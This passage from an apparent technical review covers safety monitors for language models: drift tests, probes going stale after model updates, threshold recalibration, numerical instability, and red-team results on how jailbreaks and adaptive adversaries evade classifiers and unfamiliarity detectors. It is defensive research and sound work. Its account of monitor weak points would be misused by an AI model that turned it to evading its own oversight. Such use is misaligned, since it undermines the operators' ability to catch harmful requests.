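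These delays are for an extreme change, from entirely harmless traffic to mostly harmful traffic. In a simulation where a steady fraction of scores was shifted, the KS test reached 80% detection only when that fraction was at least 20%, and it took about 365 requests. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small excesses over the normal level, could detect a fraction of 4% but took about 930 requests. Misuse may make up far less than 4% of real traffic.

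Leong also checked whether the KS test detected a shift sooner when the average embedding (the classifier's internal representation of the text) had moved further. Over 12 combinations of classifier and shift, the correlation between distance and delay was −0.09 (95% interval −0.63 to 0.51). With so few combinations, a moderate relationship is still possible. But there is good reason to expect a weak one, because the KS test used only verdict scores, and activations can move a long way without affecting those, as the input at (2, 40) showed. A separate test on the embeddings raised an alarm at the first opportunity in all 120 runs. An operator could run both tests, since a change in the embeddings alone may not have affected any verdicts.

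More varied harmless traffic can also cause false alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless stream with a mixture that included chat, code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic brought it down to 2.6%.

Recalibrating the verdicts was harder. After an alarm, Leong's system adjusted its conformal prediction sets by giving more weight to calibration examples that resembled the new traffic. It computed the weights by training a classifier to distinguish old embeddings from new ones. For three of the four safety classifiers, the old and new embeddings could be separated perfectly, so every calibration example got the minimum weight and the adjustment had almost no effect. Reducing the embeddings to 32 principal components helped. On real jailbreaks, the share of Llama Guard's prediction sets that contained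 the correct label rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, close to the 90% target. Leong did not measure how many of these sets contained both labels, so some of the improvement may have come from abstaining more often.

### Testing by betting

An operator who runs a test every day with a 5% false alarm rate should expect a false alarm about every 20 days. Testing by betting controls false alarms over the whole life of a monitor, even though the operator checks the result after every request. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe the following game, which starts with one unit of imaginary wealth:

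1. Use past data to choose a witness function, a score that should be higher if the traffic has changed.
2. Choose the size of the bet, λ.
3. When the next request arrives, compute the return r, which is its witness score minus the average witness score on a calibration set of familiar requests.
4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λr.
5. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α.

If the traffic has not changed, every betting strategy has an average return of zero, so large winnings are evidence of a change. In a single game where the average for familiar traffic is known exactly, the probability that the bettor's money reaches 1/α times the starting stake without a change is at most α, however long the game lasts.

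For example, let the witness score be 1 if a request's unfamiliarity score is above the familiar median and 0 otherwise. Familiar requests average 0.5, so with λ = 0.4 each request multiplies the wealth by 1.2 or 0.8. If a change puts 70% of requests above the old median, the wealth typically grows by about 6% per request and reaches 100 after about 76 requests. If only 55% are above it, a bet of λ = 0.4 is too large and the wealth typically stays flat. With λ = 0.1, the wealth would reach 100 after about 1,200 requests.

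A single game also reacts slowly to a late change. With λ = 0.4, a thousand familiar requests typically reduce the wealth to about a billionth of a unit, which the game must win back first. Zhou and colleagues therefore start a new game at every request and add up the wealth of all the games:

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λ_t r_t), with M₀ = 0

Because new games keep starting, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the guarantee is now that the average wait for one is at least 1/α requests. A service with a million requests a day could set the threshold at ten million and average at least ten days between false alarms. This high threshold slows detection only a little. In the example with 70% of requests above the median, a game that starts at the change reaches ten million after about 266 requests.

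In practice, the operator must estimate the familiar average from the calibration set. Zhou and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds as this set grows, and 30 examples were enough in their tests. I expect problems on much longer streams if the witness function is fixed.

In the example above, the familiar average estimated from a set of 30 has an 18% chance of being 0.4 or lower instead of 0.5. With an estimate of 0.4, the wealth would typically grow by 2% per request even if nothing had changed, and would reach ten million after about 800 requests. In Leong's simulations of a similar test, false alarm rates over 500 requests were at most 0.8% when the average was known, but between 1.0% and 4.5% when it was estimated from 500 scores.

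Zhou and colleagues' method is attractive mainly because it can keep learning what to look for. One version trains a classifier to tell recent embeddings from earlier ones, and another has a language model propose yes-or-no questions. In a stream of restaurant reviews, where the share that mentioned the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%, the question version was the fastest practical method at detecting the change, and it often found the right question. On clinical notes that an AI system drafted before and after a known model update, the embedding version was faster because the update had changed the whole structure of the notes.

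A simple window can detect a change faster than betting. When Leong gave both methods the same 500 reference scores, the KS test took 27.5 requests on average and a betting test took 35.7.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that some betting tests add each new score to the reference set, so scores from after a shift gradually make later ones look typical. A fixed reference set avoids this, but the operator must then decide when to replace it.

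### Stale probes after a model update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and tested them again after 12 kinds of update. Some updates were quantisation, which stores numbers at lower precision to save memory. Others were fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, which developers can keep separate or merge into the model's weights. QLoRA trains an adapter on a quantised model. In the table, a stale probe is one whose AUROC fell by at least 0.05, and an unusable one ended below 0.70:

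| Update | Median change in AUROC | Stale | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three families) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

How often probes became stale also depended on the concept they detected. Across all updates, 57% of probes for personal information became stale, compared with 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests that a model should refuse. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the features that the personal-information probes used.

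Duan could partly predict the damage from information available before the update, such as the type of update, the layer and the distance between the two classes. For update types that were not in the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. For a new language model, the advantage was small (0.67 versus 0.64). These predictions can help an operator decide which monitors to check first, but they are not accurate enough to replace the checks.

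The updated activations usually still contained the information the probes needed. New probes trained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels, called realignment. The operator runs the same prompts through both versions of the model, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies this map before the frozen probe. Realignment repaired all 111 stale cases in the test, though the criterion was lenient: recovering half the loss or exceeding an AUROC of 0.70 was enough. The scores were still good, and harmfulness probes reached about 0.96, slightly above their original 0.95.

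Even large updates can leave a probe's ranking intact. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applied harmfulness probes from four base models to chat and reasoning models built from them. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC never fell by more than 0.015, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC. This is partly because a 35° rotation still leaves cos 35°, or 82%, of the separation along the old direction. Tsatsos also chose layers where harmfulness was easy to detect, while Duan tested six fixed layers and more fragile concepts.

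A different probe design could reduce the problem. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes that describe an activation by its relation to a set of anchor examples. If an update moves the anchors and the new inputs together, this description changes little.

### The right ranking with the wrong threshold

A probe can keep its AUROC after a model update and still raise many more false alarms. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept them fixed across 18 comparisons of public model versions. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, and fell by at least half in one. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in all eleven of these comparisons, and none of the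 18 met Duan's criteria for a stale probe.

Suppose harmless prompts' scores are normally distributed and the threshold is set to flag 1% of them, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the ranking stays the same, but the monitor now flags 15% of harmless prompts.

Using stored harmless prompts to reset the threshold brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, without new labels. Realignment restored the rate less reliably, and one version left it off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. An operator should therefore reset the threshold after every update, even after a realignment.

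### When distances mislead

Updates affect unfamiliarity scores too, because the operator fitted the mean and covariance to the old activations. Suppose an update adds 0.5 to one of 4,096 activation entries, whose standard deviation on familiar data was only 0.01. The change adds about 2,500 to every input's squared Mahalanobis distance, which normally averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90, so every request looks extremely unfamiliar. But if the probe gives that entry almost no weight, its classifications are as accurate as before. The operator can fix the score by running the monitor's training prompts through the new model and refitting the mean and covariance.

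The opposite failure, in which an update breaks the probe but the activations still look normal, is harder to notice. In a simple example, the first entry of an activation represents harm and the second represents formality. Each entry is either 2 or −2, and all four combinations are equally common. If an update swaps the two entries, the activations still form the same four clusters, so distances look normal, but a probe that relied on the first entry now detects formality and its AUROC for harm falls to 0.5. The distribution of its scores is also unchanged, so a stream test would not raise an alarm either. Testing the probe on labelled prompts would reveal the failure immediately, which is a good reason to keep some for every update.

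### Geometric stability as a drift signal

Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, proposes a way to measure, without labels, how much an update has changed a model's representations. The method computes the cosine distance between every pair of prompts in both the old model and the new one. The drift is one minus the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. If the same prompts remain close together and the same ones far apart, the drift is near zero.

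Raju compared this with two established measures. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarity patterns of two sets of activations and is most sensitive to the directions with the most variance. Procrustes distance rotates one set to match the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Across 23 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the average drift was 25.1% by the new measure and 12.9% by CKA. When Raju gradually added noise to 26 text-embedding models, the new measure crossed a 5% alarm threshold before CKA in 73% of them and tied with it in the rest. When accuracy had fallen by less than 1%, the new measure and CKA each raised false alarms 7.3% of the time, compared with 44% for Procrustes distance.

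The early warnings are less impressive than they sound, because a measure that gives larger numbers will cross a fixed 5% threshold sooner. All three measures predicted the loss of accuracy about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.927 and 0.937, and they were nearly tied at detecting small LoRA changes (AUROCs of 0.987 to 0.990). Raju also measured accuracy by cross-validation, which suggests that the classifier was retrained at each noise level. If so, the results show whether the information survived but not whether a frozen probe could still use it.

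None of the three measures would detect the swap of harm and formality. Raju describes the new measure as sensitive to rotations. This can be true of one version, which splits the entries into two groups, but the formula for comparing two models uses distances between whole activations, and swapping two entries doesn't change those distances. Geometric drift is a useful reason to check a monitor, but low drift is not evidence that the monitor still works.

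### The same model with different numbers

Activations can vary even when neither the model nor the request has changed. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how batch size and numerical precision affected sentiment and spam probes for three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

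Probes on the last token of the prompt were very stable, with only 0.076% of verdicts changing between runs. Probes on generated text were less stable, with 2.8% of verdicts changing at the twentieth generated token. Most of those changes came from differences in the generated text. Rounding can decide which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may then differ. Where the two runs had produced different tokens, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the tokens matched.

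Most of these changes don't show up in average accuracy because they go in both directions and largely cancel out. At the twentieth token, accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points. AUROC also barely changed, since most affected cases had scores very close to the threshold. The server's workload partly determines which side of the threshold such scores fall on, so it makes sense to send a narrow band of scores around a blocking threshold to the second stage instead of blocking some of them automatically. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive than these figures suggest, because they operate at low false positive rates on harder cases.

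These results seem to conflict with *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), which reports that simulated drift of only 1–2% can break safety classifiers built on embeddings. At the largest drift it tested, even high-confidence predictions were right only 36% of the time. Khatri's rounding noise was also about 1% of an activation's length in the noisier format, but the two percentages may not be on the same scale. If 2% drift means noise of 0.02 in every entry, then for a 4,096-entry vector with length 1, the noise would be longer than the vector itself.

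Unfamiliarity scores based on nearest neighbours are more sensitive to rounding than linear probes are. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the sets of ten nearest neighbours from two runs overlapped by about 95% at the prompt. The distance to the tenth neighbour should barely change when two near-tied examples swap places, but a score that depends on the neighbours' labels could jump.

An operator who needs to reproduce a verdict, for example after a user's complaint, can use 32-bit precision. When Khatri changed only the batch size at that precision, none of 201,960 verdicts changed. For generated text, the operator can also save the text and rerun it through the model under fixed settings.

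A monitor also needs an explicit check for values that are "not a number" (NaN). In float16, another 16-bit format, Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded the format's maximum value, and most of the stored values became NaN. In most programming languages, testing whether NaN exceeds a threshold returns false, so a monitor without this check would let every request pass.

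## Does the uncertainty signal hold against an adversary?

Nearly all the results so far concern inputs that are unfamiliar to the monitor by accident, such as a doctor's dictated notes, which nobody wrote with the monitor in mind. These results don't carry over to inputs chosen by an adversary, because a detection rate is an average and an adversary looks for the inputs the monitor misses. Someone who wants help with a crime, for example, may choose their wording because it looks ordinary.

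Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the ways to word a harmful request. Someone who tries 50 independently chosen wordings has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. But on average, 19 attempts raise an alarm before the first one passes, so an operator who counts alarms per account can often act before one gets through.

The gap can be very large for images. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) tested detectors on unfamiliar photographs with small changes chosen to make them look familiar. When the changes could reach about 3% of the brightness range, one standard score had an AUROC of 0.035, meaning it almost always rated an altered photograph as more familiar than a truly familiar one.

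Their defence, ROSS, scores 25 noisy copies of each image, takes the median and gives a bonus to high scores that vary little between copies. The amount of noise sets a trade-off:

| Noise level | AUROC, unaltered images | AUROC, largest changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Smoothing clearly helps, but no setting does much better than chance against the largest changes.

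### Must an attack look unusual?

Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks have to be atypical. Safety training teaches a model to refuse ordinary harmful requests, so a prompt that gets past this training must depart from normal language somehow. If so, a detector like their T3, which flags prompts that are unlike typical safe ones, could catch attacks that nobody has seen before.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how two jailbreaks affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other, which suggests that both took the model well outside its normal conditions. But the difference between them suggests that jailbreaks don't all need to take the model equally far from those conditions, and Cunningham and colleagues expect adversaries to find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

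The argument also shows only that an attack is unusual relative to the model's safety training, whereas T3 compares prompts with a different reference set. An attack could therefore evade T3 by being atypical only in ways T3 does not measure. If the model would answer a plainly worded harmful request, the attack may not need to be atypical at all.

Ganguly and colleagues prove that, given a very large reference set, T3's precision feature averages 1 for safe prompts and 1 − α for harmful ones, where α is the share of harmful prompts that fall outside the region where safe prompts occur. If an adversary keeps every harmful prompt inside that region, α is zero and precision averages 1 for both kinds of prompt, so it can't distinguish them. Another feature, coverage, can still respond if harmful prompts are common where safe ones are rare, but the proof of this concerns averages over many prompts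 and doesn't guarantee that T3 will flag any particular one.

T3's benchmark results don't show whether its uncertainty signal holds against an adversary, because the benchmarks are fixed collections of prompts that nobody wrote to look typical to T3. Research has found that people can evade detectors that read activations, including unfamiliarity detectors.

### Detection is almost as hard as classification

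It may seem much easier to notice that someone has tampered with an input than to classify the input correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. Suppose a detector either rejects or correctly classifies every version of an input within distance ε of the original. We can then build a classifier that is correct for every version within ε/2:

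1. Run the detector on the altered input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds because the original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Anything the search finds is at most ε from the original, so its label is correct. In the same way, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

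The search would take far too long in practice, but it needs no extra training data, so the theorem is a useful check on bold claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. The results for one of these, a well-known detector based on Mahalanobis distance, implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy on altered images, while the best real classifier reached 59%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and stronger tests later broke many of the detectors.

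The theorem counts false alarms as errors, so it applies less strictly to a monitor that can send many harmless requests to a second stage. It also assumes that the altered input keeps its original label, so it does not cover entirely new requests.

### Are Bayesian models more robust?

Bayesian networks should become more uncertain on strange inputs, so researchers once hoped they would naturally resist adversaries. *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reported a significant gain in robustness, but it used images altered to fool an ordinary network, not the Bayesian one.

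Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, re-examined several such claims and traced the apparent robustness to errors in the code. They then trained Bayesian image networks with four methods, including a slow one that researchers consider the gold standard. Simple attacks made all of the networks misclassify altered images, and the networks' uncertainty did not reliably identify the alterations. Attacks could also make the networks reject familiar images, which would overload a monitor's second stage.

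This is less surprising given that a Bayesian probe's variance takes no account of who chose the input or why.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, conclude that the model has to represent the adversary explicitly, so they add a probability distribution over the ways an adversary might alter an input. After deployment, one version of their defence infers which original inputs could have produced the one it received and averages the predictions for them, which takes a lot of memory and computation. The other version does the heavy computation during training, by treating each label as if it belonged to an altered copy of the example. Both depend on assumptions about the adversary, although Arce and colleagues found that training on a range of attacks can also protect against other kinds.

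Making the verdict score robust does not necessarily protect the unfamiliarity score. In a two-dimensional example, *HALO* (2025) finds that standard adversarial training of a classifier is not enough to detect unfamiliar inputs robustly, even though a perfect solution exists. The training also has to include altered versions of unfamiliar examples.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate replaces testing against known attacks with a mathematical guarantee about every change up to a stated size. For example, with the earlier linear probe, whose weights are (1.5, 0), changing an activation by a vector of length at most 1 changes w·h + b by at most 1.5. Any change of this size that reverses the verdict must therefore leave w·h + b between −1.5 and 1.5, which corresponds to scores between 0.18 and 0.82. If the operator sends all scores in this range to a second stage, that stage will receive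 every input whose verdict was reversed this way.

To cover changes of length 2, the operator would have to widen the range to between −3 and 3. The probe's typical harmful and harmless examples lie exactly at those limits, so about half the familiar traffic would go to the second stage.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, apply this principle to image networks. Their method requires a bound on how fast the network's output can change, called a Lipschitz constant. For networks designed to have a known bound, the method certifies that it detects every successful attack within the stated radius. For ordinary networks, they estimate the bound locally. On one such network, their detectors rejected every successful attack in the tests, but the formal guarantee covered only 62–82% of those attacks.

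False alarms can be a serious problem. At a radius of 0.5, one detector flagged 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarial training of the network cut this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues make no claim about larger changes.

Earlier work certified the detection of unfamiliar images. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) obtained guarantees with almost no loss of accuracy on familiar images. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combined an ordinary classifier with a certified detector to limit how confident the system could become near an unfamiliar image. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) concluded that certified methods still could not compete with adversarial training when images were changed by the usual amount. *Diffusion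 Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) extended certificates to standard detectors.

A certificate may also cover something other than detection. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a detector with a certified limit on false alarms. The certificate held throughout, with an average false positive rate between 4.5% and 5.8%, but the detection rate fell from 61.5% to 0.4% as unfamiliar inputs came to resemble familiar ones. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that the word "guaranteed" can lead users to expect more security than certificates provide.

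### Why free-form text is harder to certify

Text has no equivalent of a slight change in an image's brightness, so *CluCERT* (2025) measures change by the number of tokens that differ. It certifies that a classifier's prediction stays the same for up to a certain number of substitutions. Other certificates listed in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) cover added suffixes, insertions or synonym swaps.

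None of these measures follows meaning closely. "The meeting starts at noon" and "We begin at twelve o'clock" mean much the same but share almost no words, so a certificate for two or three substitutions would not cover the paraphrase. "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a bread" differ by only one word, so a certificate that guaranteed the same verdict for both would guarantee a wrong verdict on one of them.

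*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the distance between vector representations of two texts, which can remain small under paraphrase. But models differ in which texts they represent as close in meaning, especially in specialised fields, so the guarantee would depend on the model used to measure the distance. The probe certificate above has a related gap, because it covers only changes to the activation up to a certain size, and a single new word could cause a much larger change.

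### How production monitors fared

Without a certificate, developers have to rely on people and programs that try to defeat the monitor. Kramár and colleagues tested their monitors for cyberattack requests on publicly known jailbreaks and on new prompts from an automated red team, a language model instructed to get past the safeguards:

| Monitor | Known jailbreaks missed | Red-team prompts missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
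|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 70.5% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
| Windowed attention probe | 2.4% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Probe found by automated search | 11.3% | 27.6% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 33.9% | 6.7% |

The windowed probe outperformed both Gemini models on known jailbreaks but did worse than both on the new prompts. An operator who tested it only on public jailbreaks would have badly overestimated it. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the adversary adjusts to the defence.

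Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four successive systems that protect Claude models. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
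| Two such classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack on the system with the probe that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. This is encouraging, but testers found only one vulnerability, which is too few for a precise comparison. At the first system's rate, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the paid programme also found attacks on the third system that worked across questions, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

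### Activations, replies and independent checks

Activation monitors seem to withstand attacks better than text classifiers in some settings. *Activation Monitoring*, a study from 2024, reports that simple probes were more robust than text classifiers at every level of adversary access tested. Kramár and colleagues cite later work in which probes were a stronger defence than language models against requests written in cipher. A likely reason is that the protected model must understand a request to answer it, so its activations have to contain the meaning even when another model can't decode the text. This argument supports the verdict score but gives no reason to expect that the activations will look unfamiliar.

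Monitors can also read the reply as the model generates it. An adversary can word a request in many ways, but a useful answer has to contain the harmful information in some form. Cunningham and colleagues found that some requests that looked harmless became detectable once the model began to answer, while some replies looked harmless without the request. A classifier that read both together had less than half the vulnerability rate of separate classifiers for requests and replies. Kramár and colleagues studied only prompts and listed this as a limitation.

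A probe that reads replies has to score each token before it knows how the reply will end, but the training label applies to the whole conversation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's output, w·h + b, over 16 tokens and weight each position in training in proportion to the exponential of that average. If one passage averages −4 and another 4, the second gets over 99.9% of the weight. As a result, the harmless opening of a harmful conversation hardly affects training, but training heavily penalises a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation. On about 7,000 stored red-team conversations, a probe using all layers missed only about 1.4% of attacks, and probes using fewer layers did worse.

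A probe and a text classifier tend to make different errors, so pairing them can help, but how much depends on how the operator connects them. Suppose each misses 5% of harmful requests, independently of the other. If both read every request and either can stop it, 0.25% of harmful requests get through, and someone who tries 50 wordings has a 12% chance of success, compared with 92% against one monitor alone. In a staged pipeline that needs both to flag a request, 9.75% get through. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold. In an earlier staged system, Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to flag the vast majority of known attacks. Even if the two monitors' errors are independent on ordinary traffic, they may not be when an adversary searches for wordings that fool both.

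If a high unfamiliarity score can also trigger the second stage, an adversary has to keep both scores low. The red-team tests didn't include an unfamiliarity score, so they don't show how much harder this would make an attack.
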